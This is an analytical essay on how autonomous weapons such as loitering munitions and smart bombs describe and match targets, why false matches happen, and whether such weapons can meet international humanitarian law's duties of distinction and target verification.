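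Suppose the lorry is travelling at 10 metres a second and passes behind a barn. The tracker predicts that it will reappear two seconds later, 20 metres further on. But the driver has stopped behind the barn, and a farmer's van pulls out from the far side just when the lorry was due to reappear. The van scores 0.7 out of 1 for resemblance, above the tracker's threshold of 0.6, so the box moves to the van. After a few updates the stored picture shows the van, which now scores 0.95, higher than the score before the mistake.

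Smoke can pull the box off the lorry more gradually. As it covers part of the lorry, each update to the stored picture includes a little more smoke, and the box drifts away with the cloud. A car overtaking the lorry can also pull the box away, because the box contains both vehicles for several frames. Designers can reduce these errors by updating the stored picture less often or requiring a closer match, but the tracker may then lose a lorry when it turns a corner.

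A Russian Lancet-3 drone's tracker may have slipped like this. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which the drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. We can't tell from the footage alone whether the tracker slipped or something else went wrong. If the tracker did slip, and the specified error rate allowed for it, the debris was a false match, and the drone could as easily have hit a parked car.

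The longer the tracker has to follow the operator's chosen target without help, the greater the risk that it slips off that target. At 30 frames a second, it has to find the target again 300 times in ten seconds. If the chance of a slip were 1 in 10,000 per frame, a figure made up for illustration, the risk would be about 3 per cent over ten seconds and 16 per cent over a minute. Real slips cluster around smoke, cover and traffic, so a minute of tracking over an empty field may be safer than five seconds over a junction.

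### Spiderweb and the Switchblade 600

In June 2025 Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. Tan writes in Just Security that operators chose the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could still correct its flight path and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

Correcting the flight path towards a marked aircraft is easy because a parked aircraft doesn't move out of sight. A drone that ranks several aircraft, however, is doing some of the target selection. At an airfield this probably did little to make the description ambiguous, since almost everything shaped like a bomber on a military runway is a bomber, and the Ukrainians would presumably have been content to hit any of them. Above a civilian airport, the same software would have matched a very different set of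 objects.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, relied on tracking for a much shorter time. According to Tan, earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. The tracker therefore had few frames in which it could slip off the target.

Jamming can also begin before the operator has marked a target. Focus's *Пилоты сбивают дипстрайки*, a Ukrainian news report from January 2026, describes a Switchblade 600 that a Ukrainian team launched at an important Russian target. When the drone lost contact, it flew back to a fallback point and circled there. This is a good response for a weapon without a marked target, because the weapon doesn't search for something else to hit.

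A monitoring system had wrongly labelled the Switchblade drone as hostile, so Ukrainian jammers cut its link. The crew of an interceptor drone then shot it down because it was labelled hostile, circled like an enemy drone and looked like a Russian V2U. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines captured drones, said the two types are so alike that he wouldn't have recognised the Switchblade quickly either if he hadn't studied it. The crew had to identify the drone through a camera in very little time, and software trained on pictures of V2Us would have to tell the same two shapes apart.

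Some newer weapons continue an attack instead of turning back when they lose the link to their operator. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can do this if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, sometimes using a library of permitted targets. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects an operator to guide a drone to the target's area, after which the drone searches for the target by itself. There is no problem if it finds the object the operator had in view. But once the drone has to search, the target description has changed from one particular lorry to any lorry like it.

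### A profile learned from examples

To build a learned profile, engineers collect and label pictures of missile launchers, for example, and of other things. A program then adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model gives high scores to the pictures labelled "launcher" and low scores to the rest. Horowitz describes the use of such a model as a loop. The drone flies to an area, and its software checks one image after another for a Russian tank until it detects one.

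Nobody has written down what counts as a launcher. If *f* is the trained model and *c* the match threshold, the match set is

*M* = {*x* in *A* : at some moment in *T*, the camera's picture of *x* gets a score *f* of at least *c*}

Nobody can list every picture that *f* would score above *c*, whereas someone laying a mine can work out what weighs more than 10 kilograms. The model will also score things that its designers never considered. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a short Lieber Institute article by Sari, gives the example of an ice-cream van that a sensor might mistake for a mobile rocket launcher. Both are vehicles with something large on the back, and the training pictures may have included no ice-cream vans.

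The model may also learn features that accompany the target but aren't part of it. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on muddy tracks at the edge of a wood, mud and trees can raise the score. Sari describes the features a model uses as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and says the weapon's reliability depends on how well the two correspond.

The choice of examples therefore largely determines what counts as a target, as a written definition would. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons analyst who says that developers trained Ukraine's Hornet drone on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away. Footage from the war is probably the best source of images of Russian lorries as they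 look now, including the mud on them. However, the risk of false matches depends more on how many civilian lorries the footage contained.

### The SPICE-250

Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer, announced in June 2019 that it had added target recognition based on machine learning to its SPICE-250, a glide bomb with a range of 100 kilometres. The bomb already used its camera in a simpler way, which Janes describes as comparing the view of a fixed target with reference data stored before the mission. This is similar to attacking coordinates, because the stored data describe one place.

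*Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reproduces the company's account of the newer mode, in which the pilot selects a type of target during the flight and allocates a target to each bomb. The bombs fly to the vicinity of the targets by inertial navigation, recognise them, and home in on them either alone or with a person supervising.

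"Allocates a target" suggests that the pilot has chosen a particular vehicle, but the bomb still has to find that vehicle on arrival. If it searches by type, its match set includes every nearby vehicle that the model recognises as that type. As with the fighter pilot's missiles that lock on after launch, the description then singles out the chosen vehicle only if limits on place and time exclude the others.

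In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Gideon Weiss, a marketing manager at Rafael, said that engineers load 3D models of the targets into the bomb, which can separate a convoy of interest from other vehicles that it has "learned" to ignore. A vehicle in neither group still gets a score, and nobody has decided in advance whether that score will be above or below the threshold. Weiss acknowledged that the algorithm "is indifferent to the actual data fed to it" and that recognition becomes more robust as the data represent the target better.

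The bomb also has a two-way link that streams video, so a crew can abort the attack or choose another target until a few seconds before impact. This guards against hitting the ice-cream van, as long as the link works and somebody is watching. Weiss left it to users to decide how probable a match has to be and whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target. He said Rafael might add automatic selection of a second target if customers wanted it. With that option, if a launcher drove away before the bomb arrived, the bomb would target the next-best match, just as the tanker becomes the best match when the cruiser has gone.

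### The V2U and the petrol stations

Less is certain about Russia's V2U drone, which was first used in combat in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

The best-documented strike took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. According to Beskrestnov's account in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), seven V2Us formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a nearby market. The article suggests that the software may be unable to distinguish some civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have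 programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets, since soldiers on both sides often drive them.

The explanations give opposite results under the test. If the Russians wanted to hit army lorries, the vehicles at the depot were false matches and the description was ambiguous. If they wanted to hit any vehicle, the description led the drones to their intended targets, at least as far as vehicles were concerned. The second case is morally worse, and a better camera would not improve it.

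An operator may also have chosen the targets. The Long War Journal reports that a person can fly the V2U by hand over a mobile-phone network. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the components for operator control, and says the drone is probably fully autonomous. The Russians have changed the design, so both reports may be right about different versions. Settling the question for the Velykyi Burluk strike would require the wreckage.

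By May 2026 V2Us were attacking petrol stations in Kharkiv, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). On 6 July a cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators told the *New York Times* that the drone had no antenna to receive an operator's signals. According to Meduza's summary of their findings, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, and the drone picks the final target, such as propane tanks, when it arrives.

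Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone never reached its chosen target. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Like the house near Sofia, the wall was not something the weapon had accepted as a target, so the test doesn't cover it. The propane tanks were probably not a false match either, because somebody had trained the drone to find such tanks and sent it to a petrol station. The description may well have been unambiguous, but the attack was still wrong because the chosen target was a petrol station full of civilians.

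The investigators could read the drone's code, which listed the kinds of object it was meant to attack. The list is useful evidence of what the developers intended, but a label such as "propane tank" doesn't show what other objects the model classifies as propane tanks.

### Why accuracy is the wrong number

Weiss told C4ISRNET that flight tests had "proven the robustness" of the SPICE-250's recognition, but he gave no error rates. Nobody can calculate an error rate for the V2U because the only evidence is wreckage and strikes. Even a published accuracy figure could mislead, because it combines missed targets with false matches.

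Suppose an army tests a model on 500 launchers and 500 civilian lorries, none of which appeared in its training pictures. It then repeats the test twice, changing one condition each time. The results are invented.

| Test conditions | Launchers accepted | Lorries accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region and weather as the training pictures | 475 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 97% |
| Same region, under snow | 350 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 84.5% |
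| Another region, where people drive different lorries | 475 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 92.5% |

Snow lowers accuracy more than the change of region does, but all the additional errors are missed launchers. The change of region lowers accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points but makes false matches ten times as common. If there are fifty lorries in the area and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match rises from about 40 per cent to more than 99 per cent. An army that considered only accuracy would ground the drones in snow and send them to the new region.

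A new viewing angle can do the same kind of harm. A launcher has a recognisable outline from the side, but from directly overhead both it and a timber lorry look like long rectangles. Camouflage that only hides the target mostly causes missed detections.

Deliberate deception can make a drone miss a target or mistake something else for one. Weiss was concerned with misses when saying that recognition software must adapt faster than an enemy can change its appearance. False matches arise when an enemy makes something else resemble a target, and they are most dangerous when the decoy is near civilians. Successfully hiding a target can also shift the risk to bystanders if the drone goes on to the next candidate, as the Exocets apparently did in 1982.

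An attacker with many cheap drones can make up for misses by sending a few more, but each extra drone brings another chance of a false match. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study from November 2026 of Russian long-range autonomous weapons, remarks that quantity cancels out even a 25 per cent error rate. This is true only of misses. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day. If a quarter of 40 drones hit the wrong object, there would be ten wrong strikes a day, and doubling the number of drones would make it twenty.

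### Confidence scores and refusal

An obvious remedy is to let the drone attack only when the model is very confident. What this achieves depends on how the model calculates confidence. Many classifiers give each class *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and convert it like this:

confidence in class *i* = e^*z*ᵢ ÷ (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂ + … + e^*z*ₙ)

The results always add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the classes are launcher, tank and howitzer, and an ice-cream van gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The confidence that it is a launcher is

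e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 94 per cent

Raw scores of 14, 11 and 10 would produce the same 94 per cent, because only the differences between the scores matter. The figure means that the van looks much more like a launcher than like a tank or a howitzer. Adding a class for "anything else" helps, but the model learns that class from examples too, and they can't cover every other object.

Engineers can calibrate the confidence scores so that 94 per cent of the test objects scored at 94 per cent really are launchers. But the calibration holds only when the mix of objects is similar to that in the test. As with Patriot's missile symbol, most matches can be wrong when real targets are rare. If half the test objects were launchers but only one vehicle in 1,000 in the target area is, a match with 94 per cent confidence has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of being correct. Armies would do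 better to use confidence to rank matches than to treat it as the chance that a match is correct.

Another remedy is for the software to reject any image that differs from everything in its training data by more than a set limit. This removes some of the objects that the designers never considered, provided they look unusual. It does little to exclude the ice-cream van if the van closely resembles the launchers in the training data. It can also reject real targets, such as a launcher under fresh snow.

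An army could require the model to classify the object as a target from several sides before the drone attacks. This could help rule out lookalikes, since a van that resembles a launcher from the front may not from the rear. Successive frames from the same angle add much less, because the model tends to repeat the same error on them.

All these checks depend on the drone having a safe alternative to attacking. A drone that rejects every vehicle will eventually run low on power, and if its designers programmed it to attack the best remaining match at that point, the checks will only have delayed the strike.

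### Testing in the place of use

Testing can put an upper limit on the remaining risk. If a model makes no false match in tests on *n* independent civilian vehicles, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A thousand frames of one parked van count as little more than one vehicle. For 300 vehicles the limit is 1 per cent, which is still far too high for a busy area. If fifty civilian vehicles are nearby, it would take about 15,000 test vehicles without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of any false match is below 1 per cent.

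The calculation also assumes that the test vehicles resemble those in the target area. To check the model against that area, an army could fly an unarmed drone over it, or run the model on recent reconnaissance video, and have people review everything the model accepts. This review comes closer to listing the match set than any laboratory score does. If the model accepts two launchers and a refrigerated van, the army has found a false match before anyone is hurt, and can exclude the street where the van was seen or use a different weapon.

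The list covers only the vehicles that were there, in that day's light and weather. A list made for a fenced airfield an hour before an attack is more useful than one made for a main road a week before. The army also has to use the same camera in the test as in the attack, and fly at similar heights and angles, or it will be testing a different description.

Retraining also makes test results out of date. The SPICE-250's rack can record video or still images of each bomb's approach, and Weiss expected Rafael to use such recordings for later learning. Beskrestnov said that the Russians were using the V2U's combat flights to train it. An update that teaches a model to reject refrigerated vans may also make it accept another vehicle it used to reject, so the army has to rerun the old tests on the new version.

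## People as described targets

An enemy tank is a lawful target because of what it is, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on their role, actions or condition, any of which can change while the person looks much the same. A sensor can detect only signs of these facts, such as weapons, clothing and movement.

### When an army may attack a person

Maya Brehm sets out the basic rule in a 2019 policy note for Article 36. An army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, and members of an organised armed group whose continuing function is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian, and an army may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the law protects the person.

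Even a soldier stops being a lawful target once they are captured, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The protection lasts as long as the person does nothing hostile and doesn't try to escape. The law also protects army medics and chaplains, although they may wear the same uniform as the rest of the army.

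Sometimes a clear view of what someone is doing doesn't show whether the law permits attacking them. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. The law permits an attack on the thief during the theft if the purpose is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. Camera footage of the theft would look the same in both cases.

Suppose a commander intends to strike only enemy fighters whom the law allows an army to attack. This intended set changes from moment to moment. If *I*(*t*) is the set of such people at time *t*, and *M*(*t*) is the match set at that time, the description is unambiguous only if

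*M*(*t*) ⊆ *I*(*t*) at every moment *t* in the period

With the cruiser, the danger was that another ship would be in the search area. A soldier who loses consciousness is no longer an intended target but still matches the description.

A commander who wants to kill everyone in the area passes the test, because nobody there is an unintended target. But the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter.

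### "Armed person in this area"

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a weapon might find enemy troops by treating as an enemy soldier any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. In words, this is roughly "an armed person in this area".

Four people could fit that description: an enemy soldier on patrol, another surrendering with both hands raised and a rifle slung across his back, a civilian guard with a shotgun outside a grain store, and a farmer with a rifle protecting his sheep from dogs. Only the soldier on patrol is in the intended set. The table shows who still fits after the commander adds one condition.

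| Added condition | Soldier on patrol | Soldier giving up | Guard | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Wears an enemy uniform | Fits | Fits | Fits if his jacket looks military | Does not fit |
| Hands are not raised | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Fired a weapon in the past minute | Fits if he has fired | Fits if he fired just before giving up | Fits if he has fired at a thief | Fits if he has fired at a dog |
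| Is inside a fenced military zone | Fits if he is inside | Fits if he is inside | Does not fit if the store is outside | Does not fit if the farm is outside |

Only the soldier on patrol meets the conditions on both uniform and hands, if the guard's jacket is plainly civilian and the camera makes no recognition errors. The description is then unambiguous for these four people. It does not cover enemy fighters in civilian clothes, but the test allows that.

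The description also fails when other people in the area fit it. An enemy soldier lying unconscious with a rifle strapped to his chest fits because he wears the uniform and does not have his hands raised. An army medic with a pistol fits for the same reason. A prisoner walking beside an armed captor also fits, because the captor's rifle is within half a metre of him.

Adding conditions to the description would protect some of these people. Requiring the target to have moved in the past minute would spare the unconscious soldier, but not one writhing in pain.

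No condition of this kind covers the reason for what someone is doing. If the farmer is watching the road to report troop movements to the enemy, he is probably taking a direct part in the fighting, but he still holds the same rifle and looks in the same direction. An army that loosens the description to include him will also include farmers who are only looking after their sheep. Someone who knew the village might tell them apart, but would have to identify one man or one place to the weapon.

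### The case against aiming autonomous weapons at people

Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. She compares this to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who showed characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities the attackers didn't know. People made the decisions in those attacks, but critics objected that the categories they used did not match the legal ones and weakened the protection of civilian men of military age.

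Surrender is also difficult because armies have never agreed on a single sign for it. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. It adds that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise a rifle and fire. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

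In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016), an anthropologist of technology, concludes that nobody has a definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into a recognition algorithm. An officer can order soldiers to attack only combatants without defining every case, because the soldiers will interpret the order in the situation they find. To do this they need what armed forces call situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on around them. A machine's designers have to specify in advance the conditions under which it acts. The law doesn't supply those conditions, since it essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

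She also borrows the computer scientist David Parnas's distinction between a program's ability to carry out its specification and its ability to assess whether the specification suits the situation. A weapon that kills the guard at the grain store may be carrying out its specification perfectly, so his death is evidence of a flaw in the description, not a malfunction.

Part of Suchman's argument is out of date because she relied on the lack of progress in AI by 2016, and software has since become much better at describing what people in a video are doing. Learned profiles also don't need a written definition. But a model can only use the evidence in its input, and the pictures of the two farmers contain no evidence of their reasons.

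Sparrow, a philosopher, focuses on surrender. To recognise it, a machine must perceive what people are doing as well as what they are, and then interpret signals whose meaning depends on context. He expected both tasks to remain hard for perhaps several decades, a forecast that now looks too pessimistic about perception. He considers four remedies: having the machine ask a person for permission to attack, restricting the targets or munitions, giving troops surrender beacons, and using the weapons only in certain domains such as undersea warfare. He thinks none is likely to succeed entirely.

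His conclusion is narrower than a ban, because he would accept a weapon that cannot recognise surrender if its targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact. That seems right, since a bullet can't recognise surrender either. A drone that circles for an hour is different because soldiers below it have time to surrender, and it may kill them anyway.

Some of Brehm's objections would remain even if a better target description ensured that a weapon struck only lawful targets. A soldier who sees an enemy may decide not to shoot, even when the law would allow it. With an autonomous weapon, nobody considers the individual at that moment. Brehm calls this dehumanising because the weapon treats the person as a set of data.

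### Empty areas, dropped rifles and human error

One reply is to use such weapons only where there are no civilians. Hitoshi Nasu, an international lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that this can almost entirely avoid the problem of telling civilians from fighters. This restriction would remove the guard and the farmer from the match set without a better sensor.

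Brehm objects that clearing an area shifts the burden of proof. Anyone found inside may have to show that they are not a target, when the attacker should have to show that they are. Suchman adds that the boundaries of combat zones are increasingly fluid. Both objections are weaker for a fenced strip that soldiers watch around the clock than for a village whose inhabitants have received leaflets telling them to leave. Someone too ill to leave the village still has the full protection of the law. Nasu acknowledges that even an area cleared of all civilians contains soldiers who may surrender or collapse.

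Designers could make surrender easier to detect. If a weapon finds people by their firearms, Nasu points out, abandoning the firearm can serve as a signal a machine can recognise. Under Sparrow's half-metre rule, a soldier who throws his rifle a few metres away is no longer in the match set. This is an advantage of describing targets by their weapons rather than their uniforms. But a soldier who puts the rifle at his feet still fits the description, and so does a wounded one who can't get it off his shoulder. The signal also depends on soldiers knowing what the drone responds to.

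Nathan Wood points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law protects soldiers who *clearly express* an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to work out what they secretly want. Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise someone laying down arms and raising both hands, and that some existing weapons already do so. His evidence about existing weapons is weaker than this suggests, because it consists of reported claims about South Korean sentry guns. But the legal point is sound, and it answers the objection that these weapons can't read a soldier's intentions. It doesn't help unconscious soldiers, who can't express anything.

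The remaining reply compares machines with people. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, reported in 2013 that supporters of autonomous weapons want to judge them by the conduct of the people who would otherwise make the decisions, which is "not always a very high standard". Heyns also considers whether armies might have a duty to use machines that followed the law better than soldiers do, in a passage that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Nasu asks why a drone that picks out fighters one by one should be less humane than artillery that kills them in groups.

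This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but the standard it sets depends on which people the weapon is compared with. Wood notes that the law expects less of a pilot strafing a trench than of an infantryman clearing it, because the pilot can't see who is wounded. A small drone hovering five metres above a soldier has a view closer to the infantryman's, so by Wood's reasoning its users should meet something like the infantryman's standard. He also concedes that an autonomous weapon needs at least minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its users limit it in some other way, for example to a single strike that can't hit people it has already wounded.

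Comparing a drone's error rate with that of soldiers shows which is less likely to attack people wrongly, but not whether the drone's target description is unambiguous. If frightened soldiers wrongly shoot three of every hundred surrendering enemies and a drone wrongly attacks one, the drone is the better choice for the people surrendering, but its description is still ambiguous.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

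The best-known report of an autonomous weapon hunting people concerns the Kargu-2, a small explosive-carrying quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, described the drone's use in that fighting in two paragraphs of a 548-page report.

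The panel wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that, if confirmed, this would probably be the first known time a weapon based on machine learning had been used to kill. But it was not clear that anyone had died. The panel wrote of "significant casualties", which an article in The Verge took to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. The panel was referring to those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

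STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, Shephard Media reports in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then Turkey's defence procurement chief, made a narrower denial in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He said that Turkey had the technology for autonomous attacks, but that its forces never engaged a target without fully identifying it.

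These denials are hard to reconcile with STM's marketing. The Verge article, which Rešlová also reprints, quotes the company saying that the drone uses machine learning against targets such as "vehicle, person etc." However, a brochure can at most show what a drone is able to do. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats such sales claims and official denials as about equally unreliable. It adds that an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground, so witnesses could not have determined whether the drone was operating autonomously.

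The panel's wording fits several target descriptions. An operator may have marked a particular lorry on the screen and left the drone to follow it without a link to the operator. The drone may instead have searched for any vehicle, or for any person. The word "find" suggests a search, but the panel did not report what the drones were searching for or the source of its information. Operators may also have flown every attack by hand and never used the autonomous mode.

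The software and mission settings of the drone used in Libya could narrow down what it was set to target, as the Molniya's code did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Even if the software included a class called "person", investigators would still have to find out whether anyone in Libya had selected it.

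## Whether a description can satisfy the legal duty to verify a target

An army that sends out a drone with a target description has a legal duty to check what the drone will strike. The duty is in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, and it binds states outside the treaty as customary law. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify that the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives without special protection, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack.

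The word "feasible" means that the duty requires effort rather than a guaranteed result. Sari recounts that the drafters considered saying attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military, but rejected this as unrealistic. An attacker who did everything feasible has therefore met the duty even if the description falsely matched a bus and the bus was hit. But a commander who never checked the square for bulldozers has breached it, even if the square turns out to contain only enemy tanks and the description was unambiguous by luck.

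States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Under the British manual, attackers need to give a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the risk from a misidentification.

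### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, judges how reliable the information is, classifies the target in law, and confirms that the object about to be struck is the one they classified. He calls the last part individuation.

NATO's procedure for planned attacks divides the work of verifying a target among different people at different times. Analysts collect intelligence about a building, and others check the sources. Staff then decide, with legal advice, whether the building is a lawful target. Days or weeks later, a crew makes a "positive identification" just before firing. A correct classification may be out of date by then. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit has moved elsewhere.

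An attacker can correctly classify one building as a lawful target and then hit another. According to the US account, this happened in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the target the planners had classified as lawful was a Yugoslav arms agency.

When a person picks out the target, people can complete all four parts before launch. With a weapon such as the Harpy, they can complete only the legal classification, by deciding that hostile radars of certain types are lawful targets. The weapon performs all or some of each of the other three parts.

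### The Red Cross position

The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes its targets without human involvement, so people have to make that determination before activating it. The ICRC therefore treats every strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, even if the weapon finds its target hours later. It points to a 1996 protocol under which several rules for attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

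Whoever activates the weapon must then make sure that every strike it could carry out would be lawful. In the terms of the test, that person has to check the whole match set in advance. To make this possible, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit the autonomous weapons that it would not ban outright. (It would ban those that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, understand and explain.)

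An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is a military objective by nature, whereas a hotel is one only while troops are staying there. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Such objects are easier to tell apart from civilian ones, so fewer civilian objects enter the match set. Their legal status is also less likely to change between activation and strike. A civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they are using it, but it looks the same to a sensor the day after they give it back.

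Limits on area and duration shrink the match set because fewer objects come within the weapon's reach. Confining the weapon to places without civilians or civilian objects removes all civilian false matches, although the attacker's own vehicles may still be there.

An invented example shows how these limits work together. Suppose a stretch of countryside has one civilian vehicle for every two square kilometres at any moment, and each vehicle stays for half an hour before another replaces it. The weapon wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in 1,000 if it is set to detect tanks, but one in ten if it is set to detect requisitioned lorries. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is as follows.

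| Area and period | Civilian vehicles present at some point | Weapon looks for tanks | Weapon looks for requisitioned lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres, six hours | 650 | 48% | Almost 100% |
| 10 square kilometres, half an hour | 10 | 1% | 65% |
| Either, with no civilian vehicles present | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The smaller area and shorter period make a description of a tank fairly safe, but not a description of a lorry. Real traffic would pass through a small area in minutes, so shrinking the area would help less than the table suggests.

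The ICRC's remaining limits do not change which objects match the target description. A cap on the number of strikes limits how many false matches the weapon can hit. A human supervisor who can switch the weapon off has a chance to save the bus after the weapon has selected it as a target. Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

### Sari's three objections

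Sari makes three objections to the ICRC's position in his article for the Lieber Institute. He replies that nobody can finish verifying a target before activation if the weapon will choose the target later.

The first objection to the ICRC's argument is that it depends on separating technical tasks from legal ones, and verification involves both at once. A weapon that collects sensor data and checks them against a profile is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. The ICRC could reply that a laboratory also does part of a court's work when it tests a blood sample, but the judge still decides the case. That reply works only if someone reviews the result before the strike, and nobody does so with an autonomous weapon.

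Sari's second and central objection is that Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular objects rather than a category. Deciding that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher. At activation there is no particular vehicle to classify, so the fourth part of verification can't be done yet.

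Sari supports this reading with case law. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the defence argued that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals judges rejected this zone-based approach and insisted on assessing the people attacked in specific incidents.

Sari is right that the duty concerns particular objects, but a commander can sometimes verify them as a group. Someone who has checked that every card in a pack is red knows the colour of the top card without turning it over. Similarly, the users of the CAPTOR mine could be confident that it would attack only hostile submarines, without knowing which one would come. In Sarajevo, it was false that everything in the zones was a lawful target, because civilians lived there.

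The objection is much stronger when the commander can't check in advance which objects fit the description. During a Harpy's nine-hour flight, a radar that no one has seen before may start transmitting from a roof. The commander may still be fairly confident that it is an enemy radar, but the weapon has to establish which radar is transmitting, and no one has checked what is around that radar.

The third objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. The ICRC quotes an International Law Association study, which warned that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". It also wants attackers to keep collecting and analysing information during an attack where feasible. Sari argues that if the attack begins at activation, the machine must do this collecting and analysing from then on.

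This is the weakest of the three. The ICRC partly exempts objects that are military by nature from the warning, and it would let an autonomous weapon attack only those objects. It also wants people to supervise the weapon, so a person may be collecting the information. The contradiction remains only for a weapon that keeps flying without a communications link.

Sari concludes that if people must make every legal determination before activation, and one of them is possible only afterwards, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not. The CAPTOR example suggests an exception, since in some places a commander can know enough about everything that could match the target description. But there are few such places, so the ICRC's position is much closer to a general ban than its list of limits suggests.

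### What the weapon could do after launch

Other legal duties depend on knowing the particular target. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attacker from causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Nobody can weigh the two without knowing what is near the target. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari gives designers three options for handling duties that arise after launch.

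The weapon can return control to a person and send the sensor data needed to judge the strike. This is legally the simplest option, but it slows the attack and requires a working communications link. One of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons is that these links can be jammed.

Designers can instead leave the proportionality assessment to the weapon. Sari accepts that current systems can't make the value judgements it requires. Software keeps getting better at recognising a school, but better perception would not solve the separate problem of deciding how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify.

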